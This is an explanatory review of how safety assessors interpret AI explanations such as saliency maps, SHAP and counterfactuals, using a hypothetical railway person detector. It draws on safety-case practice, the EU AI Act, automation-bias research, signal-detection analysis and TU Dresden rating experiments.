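# How engineers and safety assessors interpret explanations of AI decisions

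## What a safety assessor judges and what an explanation shows

An explanation of an AI decision is information given with an AI system's output to help a person see why the system produced it. It may be a heatmap over a photograph, a set of example images or a written account. Most current AI systems learn their behaviour from data and leave no readable rules to inspect, so researchers developed methods for producing explanations, known as explainable AI or XAI. Developers now also show these explanations to the engineers and independent assessors who decide whether a system is safe enough to use. A technically sound explanation can still lead to a bad decision if the reader draws the wrong conclusion from it.

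In a hypothetical case, a railway wants cameras beside its tracks to detect people and warn approaching trains. A developer has trained a neural network on labelled photographs of track, and an independent assessor must judge whether the system may go into service. This goes beyond current practice. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), who work for the train manufacturer Alstom, report in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that railways currently use AI only in functions that are not safety-critical. They give an obstacle on the rails as an example of a situation where lives are at stake and AI is not used.

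### Who decides, and on what evidence

The developer collects the images, trains the detector and tests it. A safety engineer, who usually works for the developer or the railway, works out what could go wrong (the system misses a child, or a false alarm halts a train in a tunnel), estimates how likely and how severe each outcome is, and sets requirements to control the risks. In a safety assessment, an assessor independent of the developers examines all of this and decides whether the system is safe enough for its stated use. The regulator has the legal power to grant or refuse approval. The operator is the railway that runs the system, including the control-room staff who see the alarms.

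Countries and industries divide these jobs differently, and an independent assessor is not always involved. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026) explains that under the EU's AI Act, providers of some high-risk systems certify their own products, while others must go to a notified body, an organisation accredited to give a neutral judgement.

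The assessor's main document is the safety case. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) defines it as an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to deploy in its context of use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adopts a scheme that divides a safety case into three components. A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as that the detector finds a standing adult at 200 metres in rain at the required rate. Evidence includes test results and hazard analyses. The argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim, and assessors often find the weakness there. For example, the test results may all be genuine, but if every test photograph was taken in summer, they may not show how the detector performs in winter.

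The rail industry also defines "safe enough" numerically. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues list the safety integrity levels, which limit how often a function may fail dangerously. The strictest level allows fewer than one such failure in 100 million hours, or roughly 11,000 years. They contrast this with the 80 to 99 per cent accuracy that AI models typically aim for. The comparison is loose because accuracy is measured per image and the hazard rate per hour, and misreading one frame doesn't necessarily mean missing a person. Still, a detector that judged one separate scene a minute with 99 per cent accuracy would be wrong about once every 100 minutes.

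### Why nobody can check a learned model line by line

With conventional signalling software, an assessor can trace a requirement from the specification to the code that implements it, and then to the test that exercises that code. This is not possible with a trained network. Developers use learning for this task because nobody can specify, in pixel values, what a person looks like when crouching at dusk, half behind a signal post. Training adjusts a very large number of weights until the outputs match the labels, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. According to Lee and colleagues, developers discover the capabilities of such systems after training.

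The usual measures of test thoroughness also fail. Code coverage is the share of a program that the tests have executed. It means little for a network that runs the same calculations on every image, because a single photograph would cover nearly all of the code. Engineers have proposed counting the artificial neurons that the tests activate, but Jia and colleagues note a dispute over whether that measure is appropriate.

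The assessor can still examine the ordinary software around the network in the traditional way, and can insist on a written statement of the conditions in which the system may operate. Testing is the most important check, but a test score shows only how often the network succeeded on the test images, not why. Suppose nearly everyone in the training photographs was a track worker in an orange vest. The network may have learnt to find orange. This is a spurious correlation, a link that is present in the training data but absent in use. Test photographs from the same source would contain the same link, so the network would score very well on them but miss a trespasser in a grey coat. An explanation could show the assessor that the network was relying on the orange vests, which the score would not reveal.

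### What each kind of explanation would show

**Feature attribution** gives each input a score for how much it contributed to an output. LIME is one of the two dominant methods. Applied to one photograph from the railway, it would divide the photograph into patches, make many copies with different patches hidden, record the detector's output for each copy and fit a simple model to the results. The weights in that simple model are the scores. As Jia and colleagues explain, LIME assumes that a simple model can mimic the complicated one near a single input.

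SHAP uses a method from game theory for dividing a prize among players, with the inputs as the players and the model's prediction as the prize. Suppose a detector's "person" score is 0.1 with the torso and legs both hidden, 0.5 with only the torso visible, 0.3 with only the legs visible and 0.9 with both visible. The torso adds 0.4 if it appears first and 0.6 if it appears second, so its share is the average, 0.5. The legs add 0.2 or 0.4, so their share is 0.3. The shares sum to 0.8, which is the rise from 0.1 to 0.9. With 50 patches, there are more than a thousand trillion combinations of hidden and visible patches, so in practice the software estimates the shares.

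The assessor would learn from attribution that the torso mattered more than the legs in this photograph, but not what about the torso mattered. Attribution also becomes unreliable when inputs are correlated, as Lefebvre Renard and colleagues warn about SHAP. If the system received both the hour and the light level, SHAP would have to consider combinations such as midnight in full sunshine, and the way it splits credit between the two inputs may misrepresent how the model uses them.

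**Saliency maps** are a form of attribution for images. They overlay an image to mark the areas that most influenced the output. Some methods compute them from gradients, which measure how sharply the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. Grad-CAM is a widely used one. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues reproduce a railway example in which a classifier has labelled a photograph "train" and the Grad-CAM overlay is reddest on the bogie, the wheeled frame under the carriage. For the trackside cameras, highlighting on the ballast or a fence would be an obvious warning. Highlighting on the person is harder to interpret. Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* that a highlighted area does not show whether the object's shape or its texture influenced the output. Because the person is wearing the orange vest,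 a detector of vests and a detector of people could produce much the same map.

**Concept-based explanations** address that ambiguity by showing what the network has detected in an input. One approach, TCAV, measures how much a predefined concept, such as "striped", matters to a prediction. Another shows images that activate the same part of the network. In the railway case, the assessor might see a grid of photographs containing traffic cones, orange tarpaulins and vests, and conclude that the network responds to orange. That conclusion is much closer to the fault. Both approaches are still limited by the people involved, because TCAV can only test concepts that someone thought to define, and someone has to decide what the images in a grid have in common.

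**Counterfactual explanations** describe a change to the input that would have altered the output. If recolouring the vest grey makes the detection disappear, the assessor has direct evidence that the detector depends on colour, at least for that photograph. According to Jia and colleagues, a good counterfactual should change few features, stay close to the original, be physically possible and come with alternatives that reach the same result through different changes. Physical possibility is hard to ensure with photographs. An algorithm that can alter any pixel may change the output by adding a speckle no person would notice. This shows that someone could fool the detector, but gives the assessor very little information about how it handles grey coats.

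**Written reasoning** would be available if the developer passed the camera image to a language model that writes out its steps before raising an alarm, for example that a figure stands two metres from the left-hand rail, that it has not moved and that a train is due. This is the easiest kind of explanation to read, and it can express a rule about distance that no heatmap could. But the model also generates this text, so a correct sentence about distance does not establish that distance triggered the alarm. The model could also write an equally fluent account of a false alarm.

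Most of these forms of explanation cover one image at a time. The developer usually chooses which images the assessor sees.

### Faithful and convincing are different properties

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the AI's output. It differs from how convincing the explanation looks, which depends on the reader. Krutský, Němeček and Peleška (2025), in *RAI at KU Leuven*, make this distinction in their proposed scheme for rating explanation methods. The scheme scores "veracity" separately from understandability, which it scores once for auditors and once for the lay people affected by a decision.

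All the methods above, except the written reasoning, are post-hoc, meaning that engineers apply them to a finished model from outside. Jia and colleagues repeat an argument by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin that such explanations must be wrong somewhere, because a completely faithful one would make the original model unnecessary. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues likewise call them a representation of the model's reasoning and "not the reality". They conclude that the only safe option at present is to use a model simple enough to read directly, such as a decision tree. That advice is better suited to tables of measurements than to camera images, on which simple models perform poorly, so the assessor of the trackside system will probably have to work with post-hoc explanations or none.

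For the vest-detecting network, an unfaithful heat map might spread heat evenly over the whole body and conceal the fault. A faithful map would put the heat on the vest, and an attentive assessor might ask why the face and legs stayed cold. But a hurried assessor would see heat on a person and move on, drawing the wrong conclusion from an accurate map. Better explanation methods alone would not prevent this mistake.

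There is also no agreed way to measure faithfulness. Jia and colleagues cite one evaluation in which plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM both passed "sanity checks", which test whether a map changes when researchers scramble the model's weights or its training labels. They cite another in which Grad-CAM did well and plain gradients did not stand out. An assessor who receives a heatmap therefore needs the safety case to explain why the developer chose that method.

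### Where explanations fit in a safety case

Jia and colleagues are more exact than most about which claims an explanation can support. Their worked example is a network that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. They built the system and the argument themselves and consulted clinicians, but they did not measure whether an assessor would decide better with the explanations than without them.

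They start with the choice of model. The network scored 0.923 on a standard measure of discrimination (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance), compared with 0.827 for logistic regression, the best of the readable alternatives. The safety case must justify giving up readability for that gain.

During training, the researchers looked for influential instances, the training examples with the greatest effect on a given prediction. They picked a patient whom one version of the network wrongly judged ready to have a breathing tube removed. Among the 15 training cases that worsened that prediction most, three were patients whose tubes had been removed and had to be reinserted within 48 hours. The researchers removed such patients from the training data. A railway developer could use the same method to trace a missed pedestrian to mislabelled photographs.

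For validation, they used feature attribution to support the claim that the network relies on medically sensible factors. Sedation level and inspired oxygen ranked highest, in line with a published checklist for weaning patients off ventilation, and ethnicity, gender and age scored near zero. For the cameras, the equivalent claim would be that detections depend on the human form. Counterfactuals supported a claim about robustness, since for one patient at least five features had to change before the prediction changed. The paper marks that branch of its argument as unfinished, because one patient proves little about the others.

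They see no role for explanations in showing that the software is built correctly and gives repeatable results, where established engineering methods apply. They also concede the more basic limit that an explanation describes what the model relies on, while clinicians must still judge whether the model should rely on it. They conclude that explanations are valuable evidence but insufficient by themselves. This is a sound account of where an explanation belongs, but the attribution step depends on an expert judging a ranking sensible. If experts accept sensible-looking rankings too easily, the claim those rankings support is weaker than it appears.

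### Judging the AI and judging a case

The assessor and the control-room operator may look at the same heatmap but need different things from it. The assessor has an AI-focused task, which is to judge whether the detector is flawed. The operator has a decision task, which is to judge, with the detector's help, whether someone is on the track now.

An explanation that helps an operator may not help an assessor, and vice versa. A box around a dark shape at the edge of the frame may help an operator find a person in seconds, but the assessor learns almost nothing from it about the thousands of scenes still to come. Evidence that the network responds to orange could be enough for the assessor to decide, but would be little use to an operator responding to an alarm. An operator who wrongly dismisses an alarm endangers the people in one place at one time, whereas an assessor who wrongly approves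 a detector endangers everyone near the line for as long as the detector is in use. Trust calibration, the match between how far a person trusts a system and how reliable it is, also works differently for the two, because the operator can learn from daily alarms while the assessor may see a system only once.

Jia and colleagues make a similar distinction. They assign explanations of the model's overall behaviour to developers, regulators and insurers for validation, and explanations of single predictions to clinicians for use at work. An experiment on doctors who accept or reject AI advice is therefore indirect evidence about assessors, no matter how expert the doctors are.

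### What the standards and the law ask

ISO 21448, a road-vehicle safety standard, comes closest to addressing the assessor's problem. Fresz and colleagues report that it recommends analysing the interpretability of machine-learning software to show that decisions rest on relevant data and not on artefacts, and that this analysis can serve as a pass/fail criterion in validation. The vest would count as an artefact. However, the standard applies only to road vehicles and does not require the analysis.

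The EU's AI Act, which normally calls the developer the "provider" and the railway the "deployer", imposes duties mostly for the benefit of people who use a system. *Article 13*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the expected accuracy and the known circumstances that could create risks, but they must include information relevant to explaining the output only "where applicable". Hummel and colleagues, who examined the Act for a hospital bed-management system, observe that it sets obligations without concrete technical requirements, and that explanation methods alone cannot meet all of those obligations.

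Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight while a system is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, with the text as consolidated to 27 July 2026, says that providers must enable overseers to interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system, among other things. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking other available information. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause that bias.

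Neither article applies yet. The AI Omnibus, an amending law, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2026). It moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, in areas such as employment and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The start date for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

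The railway cameras may not be subject to either date. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies only a handful of articles to high-risk systems in products under Section B of the Act's Annex I, and Articles 13 and 14 are not among them. The Act as adopted in 2024 listed the rail interoperability directive in that section. If the cameras come under that directive, the two articles would apply to them only indirectly, through rail legislation. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues write that the high-risk category imposes strict transparency and oversight requirements on many railway applications, but they do not mention this exception.

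These texts contain little about the assessor's own judgement. Article 14's warning about automation bias applies to the people who oversee a running system, but not to those who decide whether it should run. The ISO 21448 recommendation, as Fresz and colleagues describe it, concerns the software and does not address how well anyone interprets the analysis. In *Human factors in the age of AI*, Vatn and Myklebust (2026) report a broader lack of human-factors standards for developing and assessing modern AI systems. They expect the next edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, to cover human factors only briefly and mostly implicitly.

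## Psychological theory of why reviewers over-trust or misread explanations

Psychologists studied misplaced trust in machines long before anyone used heatmaps to explain neural networks. Most of this research was on operators, such as pilots using autopilots, plant staff using automatic controllers and radiologists using detection software. Operators' task is to make decisions, which differs from assessors' task, so the findings apply to assessors only by inference.

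### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias, which overseers should be aware of under the AI Act, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite better evidence against it, as when a control-room operator halts a train because of a false alarm while the monitor shows an empty track. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the automated aid gave no prompt, as when the operator overlooks someone on the monitor because no alarm sounded.

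*Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes experiments in which students did simulated aviation monitoring. Students with a reliable aid gave more correct responses than students with no aid, but when the aid was occasionally wrong, they made more errors. Many followed the aid even when other instruments contradicted it, although the experimenters had told them that all the other instruments were completely reliable and the aid was not.

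Alberdi and colleagues find no general agreement on what complacency means, though most accounts include contentment, unawareness of danger and a failure to examine the raw data carefully enough. Researchers had typically treated complacency and automation bias separately until Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, proposed a single model of both based on attention. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

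Experiments reviewed in *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) fit this account. Operators detected almost all of the automation's failures when monitoring it was their only task, but missed many more when they also had other work and the automation was highly reliable. To test whether inexperienced participants or an unrealistically high failure rate explained the result, researchers repeated the experiments with highly experienced pilots and with infrequent faults, and the findings were the same.

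In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues distinguish automation bias from complacency by how the aid fails. Incorrect advice triggers automation bias, and missing advice reveals complacency. They examined the first time the aid failed after a long run of correct performance, when people have the least reason to expect a failure.

Alberdi and colleagues object that "complacency" blames the operator for effects that can have other causes. They studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Earlier studies had concluded that the software either helped or had no effect on average. Alberdi and colleagues found that it reduced errors by some mammogram readers on some cases and increased errors by some readers on others, which an average conceals. These effects could occur even in readers who said they mistrusted the software.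 One proposed cause is that readers spend time working out why the software has marked harmless areas, and then fail to finish their own search. If so, telling people to be more sceptical would not prevent every error of this kind.

### Trust calibration

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable to it. Reliance is a behaviour that often accompanies trust, but an operator may trust an automatic controller and not have time to switch it on, or use one reluctantly because they have even less confidence in their own skill.

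Trust is badly calibrated when it exceeds a system's capabilities (overtrust) or falls short of them (distrust). Lee and See add a second property, resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between more and less capable systems. Suppose an assessor reviews ten detectors, of which eight are sound, and reports 80 per cent confidence in each. Her confidence is right on average, but it has no resolution. It is the same for the sound and flawed detectors, so it gives her no basis for deciding which to approve and which to reject.

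Trust can also be more or less specific. With high functional specificity, a person trusts individual functions to different degrees, for example relying on the trackside detector for standing adults but not for crouching children. With high temporal specificity, the person's trust changes with conditions, such as fog.

Lee and See divide the information that supports trust into performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Explanations of AI decisions mainly supply process information, which may carry unusual weight with an assessor because a new detector has little operating history. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, operators read a description of the automation's purpose and trusted it highly on that basis before they had seen much of its performance. A well-presented explanation could have a similar effect on an assessor,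 although the experiment did not test explanations of this kind.

### From the operator to the assessor

An assessor has weeks where an operator may have seconds, and usually has no alarms to answer in the meantime. This should reduce complacency caused by competing tasks, but may not eliminate it, because the assessor must divide that time between the heatmaps and the rest of the safety case, which includes test reports, hazard analyses and software records.

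An assessor's professional duty to doubt should also help, but many students in the aviation experiments followed their aid despite a clear warning that it could be wrong. An assessor who is sceptical in general still has to work out which of 300 heatmaps to doubt.

Assessors are also in a worse position because flawed systems may be rare among those they review, since developers have already tested the systems and withdrawn the worst. An assessor who reviews four systems a year, of which one in 20 is flawed, would see a flawed one about every five years. Wickens and colleagues had to create a long run of good performance before the first failure, but this assessor would experience such a run in ordinary work.

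The assessor also lacks the operator's daily feedback, and after approving a network that detects vests may hear nothing about it until an accident, perhaps years later. Lee and See describe a loop in which people monitor automation less often when they trust it highly, so their trust can keep growing even when the automation occasionally fails. An assessor who has heard no bad news about past approvals could enter the same loop, even if some of those approvals were wrong.

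Finally, the assessor depends on two aids, the AI and the tool that explains it. If an unfaithful heatmap spreads heat over the whole body, the assessor could make an error of commission by accepting false reassurance about the vest. The assessor could also make an error of omission by never asking about grey coats because none of the maps looks odd.

Assessors may have little basis for trusting the explanation tool. Lee and See explain that people often judge trustworthiness by category or reputation, which takes less effort than analysis. An assessor may accept a Grad-CAM map because the method is widely used, without evidence that it faithfully represents this detector. In the experiments they review, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in other controllers that worked independently, but the operators could see each controller's results. By contrast, an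 assessor who sees a heatmap highlight a fence cannot tell from the map alone whether the detector relies on the fence or the tool has misrepresented the detector.

### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits an existing belief and to interpret ambiguous evidence as support for it. An assessor who expects the detector to be sound may dismiss the highlighted fence as an error by the tool, while a suspicious colleague may take the same map as proof of a fault. Lee and See describe a related effect of trust on which information people select and how they interpret it.

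This account predicts that reviewers with different expectations will draw different conclusions from the same explanation. It also predicts that they will ask for the wrong evidence, which researchers have reported among developers using explanations at work.

A heatmap can look reassuring but provide almost no evidence that a detector is sound, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose one detector in five has learnt to find vests instead of people. In photographs of track workers, a sound detector's heatmap highlights the person 90 per cent of the time. A vest detector's heatmap does so 80 per cent of the time, because the vest is on the person. By Bayes' rule, seeing one heatmap that highlights the person should reduce the probability of a fault only from 20 per cent to about 18 per cent.

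Now suppose the assessor asks for a photograph of someone in a grey coat. A sound detector finds that person 95 per cent of the time and a vest detector 10 per cent of the time. The probability of a fault rises from 20 to about 82 per cent if the detector misses the person, and falls to about 3 per cent if it finds them. An assessor affected by confirmation bias would ask for more photographs of track workers instead, and could collect many heatmaps without learning much about whether the detector is faulty.

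### The illusion of explanatory depth

People also overestimate how much they understand. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported experiments in which people rated their understanding of how things work, wrote a detailed explanation and then rated themselves again. The second ratings were consistently lower because trying to explain the mechanism had shown people that they knew less than they thought. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

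Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, note that adults judge their own knowledge of facts, procedures and narratives much more accurately than their knowledge of how things work. An assessor would probably know whether she remembered the detector's test score or the steps of the approval procedure, but she would be less likely to notice that she could not explain how the network gets from an orange patch to an alarm.

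Expertise may not protect an assessor from the illusion of understanding. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that scientists' thinking may be subject to the same illusion, based on psychological experiments with ordinary people. It therefore applies findings about one group to another, much like the argument from operators to assessors.

The prediction is that reviewers who are given an explanation will feel they understand a system better than they can show when tested. A heatmap is especially likely to produce this gap, because reviewers can easily see where the heat lies and mistake that for knowing why the detector fired. Writing out the mechanism should narrow the gap, but in a safety case the developer usually writes the argument and the assessor reads it, so the assessor, who most needs the correction, may not get it.

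### Weighing the cost of checking

Failing to check is not always a lapse. Lee and See discuss the possibility that operators monitor at a sensible rate, weighing the effort of looking against the probability of a failure. Alberdi and colleagues report a similar argument, that operators with a heavy workload knowingly rely on an imperfect aid to save effort for other tasks.

In the simplest form of the argument, a check is worth making when *p* × *q* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability of a flaw, *q* the probability that the check would reveal it, *L* the loss that finding it would prevent and *C* the effort the check takes. Suppose, for example, that photographing people in winter clothing takes the assessor five working days and would reveal an existing flaw half the time. A missed flaw would later take her 100 working days of investigation and repeated work. If she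 puts the probability of a flaw at 20 per cent, the expected benefit of the check is 0.2 × 0.5 × 100, or ten days, so she makes it. If a persuasive heatmap lowers her estimate to 8 per cent, the expected benefit falls to four days and she skips the check.

This account predicts that people will check less when checking is harder, when the system has a good record and when an error would have minor consequences for them. It also implies that explanations can either encourage or discourage checking. A counterfactual that lets an assessor test the role of the vest in a minute should encourage it by reducing *C*, while a heatmap that merely looks convincing should discourage it by reducing her estimate of *p*. Experiments have tested part of this account by varying the effort needed to verify AI advice.

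*Reimagining explainability in expert contexts* (Simkute, 2024), a doctoral thesis based on literature reviews, workshops and a study of scientists and software developers, reports that experts find explanations frustrating and unhelpful and so do not engage with them. Such experts may feel that even a faithful explanation is not worth the effort of using it.

A decision that is rational for the assessor may still be bad for the public. In the example, *L* included only the assessor's own 100 working days. People near the railway would bear most of the harm from a missed flaw, and if *L* included that harm, a far lower probability of a flaw would justify the five-day check.

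### Explanation as support for situation awareness

Another approach complements these accounts of how reviewers go wrong by starting from what a person needs to know. Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, borrow the idea of situation awareness from aviation research. They use Mica Endsley's definition, in which situation awareness has three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean and projecting what will happen next.

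They sort explanations in the same way:

- **Perception** concerns what the AI did, including its inputs and outputs. The trackside detector reported no person in a particular frame.
- **Comprehension** concerns why it did so. The detector relied on orange clothing, and the person wore grey.
- **Projection** concerns what it will do next, what it would do in different circumstances and what would change its output. The detector will probably miss other people in grey coats.

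Sanneman and Shah place saliency maps and LIME at the level of comprehension, and counterfactuals at the level of projection. They warn that knowing why a system made one decision does not necessarily enable a person to predict others. This is a central difficulty for assessors, because approving a detector requires judging how it will handle scenes it has not yet encountered. An assessor who concludes from 20 sensible heatmaps that the detector will work next winter is using evidence about comprehension to support a projection.

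The framework uses goal-directed task analysis to decide which explanations people need. An analyst lists a person's goals and sub-goals, then the decisions each sub-goal requires, then the information needed for each decision at all three levels. For the railway assessor, one sub-goal would be to establish that the detector finds people whatever they wear. She would need to know which people it missed in testing, whether those misses had a common cause and how often that cause would arise on the line. Even a large set of heatmaps of correct detections would not give her this information. Sanneman and Shah add that irrelevant or excessive information can confuse people or increase their workload.

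They propose testing explanations with an adapted version of SAGAT, an established method. In the original, researchers freeze a simulation at random moments, ask participants about the current situation, and compare their answers with the truth. The AI version would ask about the system's behaviour. An assessor might have to predict whether the detector would find a person in a grey coat, which would test her understanding more directly than asking whether the heatmap was clear.

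The framework describes people working in a team with an AI and measures success mainly by team performance. An assessor is outside that team and must judge whether the team should exist. The framework's levels still apply, but freezing a simulation suits a pilot in a changing situation better than an assessor who can reread a document. Sanneman and Shah also say that situation awareness is necessary but not sufficient for good performance. An assessor could correctly predict that the detector will miss people in grey coats and still approve it because she underestimates how many people wear them.

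### Separating the ability to find flaws from readiness to approve

An explanation can help an assessor tell flawed systems from sound ones, or it can make her more willing to approve both. Signal-detection theory separates these effects. It assumes that each review produces some amount of evidence of a flaw, and that the assessor rejects the system when that evidence passes a threshold.

A hit here means rejecting a flawed system, and a false alarm means rejecting a sound one. The hit rate is the share of flawed systems that reviewers reject, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound systems that they reject. The function *z* converts each rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so that *z* is 0 for a rate of 50 per cent, positive above it and negative below it. The two measures are then:

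- sensitivity, *d'* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)
- criterion, *c* = −0.5 × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

A higher *d'* means reviewers distinguish better between flawed and sound systems, and 0 means they do no better than chance. A higher *c* means they require more evidence of a flaw before rejecting a system, so they are more likely to approve it. The formulas assume that the evidence is normally distributed with equal variance for flawed and sound systems.

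In a hypothetical example, reviewers judge 100 systems, 20 flawed and 80 sound, once without explanations and once with them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed systems rejected | 12 of 20 (60%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Sound systems rejected | 16 of 80 (20%) | 7 of 80 (8.75%) |
| *d'* | about 1.1 | about 1.1 |
| *c* | about 0.29 | about 0.80 |
| Correct decisions | 76 | 81 |
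| Flawed systems approved | 8 | 12 |

Without explanations, *z* is about 0.25 for the hit rate and −0.84 for the false-alarm rate. The difference gives a *d'* of about 1.1, and minus half the sum gives a *c* of about 0.29. With explanations, the *z* values are about −0.25 and −1.36, so *d'* is still about 1.1, but *c* rises to about 0.80. The explanations have made the reviewers readier to approve without helping them identify flaws.

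Alberdi and colleagues conjecture that a similar mechanism, which they call a raised diagnostic threshold, explains why some mammogram readers miss more cancers when they use software. A reader working alone might recall a patient because of a moderately suspicious feature. With the software, the same reader may become less cautious and wait for a prompt before deciding to recall the patient. Similarly, an assessor might accept a borderline test result that she would have questioned if the heatmaps had looked less reasonable.

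The psychological mechanisms should affect the two measures differently. If reviewers count a convincing but uninformative explanation as evidence of safety, *c* will rise while *d'* stays the same. If they also stop examining the test data, *d'* should fall because they have less evidence to tell the systems apart. Confirmation bias could move *c* in either direction, depending on what the reviewer expected. An explanation that reveals the detector's dependence on vests should increase *d'*.

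### Why accuracy and trust ratings are not enough

In the example, accuracy rises from 76 to 81 per cent even though reviewers with explanations approve four more flawed systems. This happens because sound systems are four times as common as flawed ones, and the reviewers make nine fewer mistakes on the sound ones. A reviewer who approved all 100 systems without examining them would be 80 per cent accurate.

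The result also depends on how many of the systems are flawed. If 50 of the 100 were flawed and reviewers rejected the same proportions of flawed and sound systems as before, explanations would lower their accuracy from 70 per cent to about 66 per cent. An experimenter could therefore make the same explanations look helpful or harmful by changing the number of flawed systems.

Accuracy also gives the two kinds of mistake equal weight. Wrongly rejecting a sound detector wastes the developer's time and money and may delay a useful safety system, but approving a flawed one may lead to deaths. In the example, the explanations prevent nine wrongful rejections but add four wrongful approvals, so they do more harm than good if a wrongful approval is more than 2.25 times as harmful as a wrongful rejection. If it is ten times as harmful, the total harm rises from 96 units to 127.

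Trust ratings have a different weakness. Suppose explanations raise reviewers' average trust rating from 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale, for sound and flawed systems alike. Reviewers are no better at telling the two apart, so the resolution of their trust, in Lee and See's terms, has not improved. The higher rating could accompany a rise in *c* and more approvals of flawed systems. Even separate ratings for sound and flawed systems would measure an attitude, whereas safety depends on which systems reviewers approve.

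A low trust rating does not show that an explanation had no effect on a reviewer's decision. The software in the mammography study could affect readers' decisions even when they said they mistrusted it, so an assessor who says she distrusts heatmaps may still approve more systems after seeing them.

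## Laboratory studies of how people rate a railway AI from its outputs and explanations

Psychologists at TU Dresden in Germany have run experiments on a task similar to the trackside assessor's. Participants looked at photographs of people near railway tracks, saw an AI's supposed interpretation of each scene, and rated how well the AI had done. The experiments are part of the XRAISE project (Explainable AI for Railway Safety Evaluations). According to TU Dresden's *New project* (2023), XRAISE investigates how explanations can improve the safety assessment of AI systems, such as one that has to tell a shadow in a camera image from a child playing on the tracks.

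The German Centre for Rail Traffic Research, part of the Federal Railway Authority, funds the project from 2024 to 2026. XRAISE also helped fund *RailGoerl24* (2025), the image collection that supplied most of the scenes in the first study below, and Müller's *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of experiments with saliency maps. A limited search found no final report from XRAISE and no study with railway assessors as participants. The raters in these experiments were all laypeople from the university's participant pool, and the average age in each sample was just under 30.

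### Rating a person detector

Müller (2025), in *How Humans Evaluate AI Systems for Person Detection in Automatic Train Operation*, ran three experiments, each with 33 new participants. An introductory video explained that the AI's only task was to detect people and that it could not judge whether anyone was at risk. Participants then worked through 48 sequences of ten photographs, with 1 to 15 people near the tracks in each photograph. A see-through red ellipse covered every person the AI had supposedly detected. There was no AI, and Müller placed the ellipses by hand to control which people the supposed AI missed, in which photographs and how often.

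For each photograph, participants rated "How well has the AI done its job?" from 0 to 100. They then rated the whole sequence and wrote down their reasons. The ellipses appeared under the label "This is what the AI has attended to", but they showed only which people the AI had found, not why. These experiments therefore concern how people judge outputs, which is the simpler part of the assessor's task.

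The first experiment compared perfect detection with two kinds of miss. In some sequences the missed person was hard to see, because of distance, poor contrast, an obstruction or an unusual posture. In others the person was in plain sight. The second experiment replaced the misses in plain sight with false alarms, in which an ellipse covered an object such as a poster or an empty safety vest. The third combined misses and false alarms in the same sequences. The average ratings of whole sequences were:

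| What the AI did | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found everyone | 95.0 | 95.1 | 95.8 |
| Missed someone hard to see | 66.2 | 65.3 | 71.5 |
| Missed someone in plain sight | 53.9 | – | – |
| Highlighted an object | – | 78.8 | – |
| Missed someone hard to see and highlighted an object | – | – | 65.1 |

Ratings of the AI fell by 24 to 30 points when it missed a person who was hard to see, and by only about 12 points more when it missed an obvious one. A false alarm lowered ratings by 16 points on its own, but by only 6 when the AI had also missed someone.

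The missed person's position affected ratings more than anything else. In the first experiment, the average rating was 36.3 when the AI missed a hard-to-see person on the tracks right in front of the train, and 81.9 when that person was far away and outside the train's path. The averages for the same two situations were 38.3 and 80.1 in the second experiment, and 44.8 and 84.9 in the third. Participants' written reasons also mentioned people's position more often than any other feature of the scenes.

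By Müller's standard, position should not have affected the ratings, because the video had said that the AI only detected people. In Müller's interpretation, participants replaced the assigned task with the broader one of avoiding collisions. A few lowered their rating because the AI had highlighted people who were obviously safe. Several lowered it because the AI had failed to highlight a dangerous object, such as a pram on the tracks, although an AI that detects only people should ignore an empty pram.

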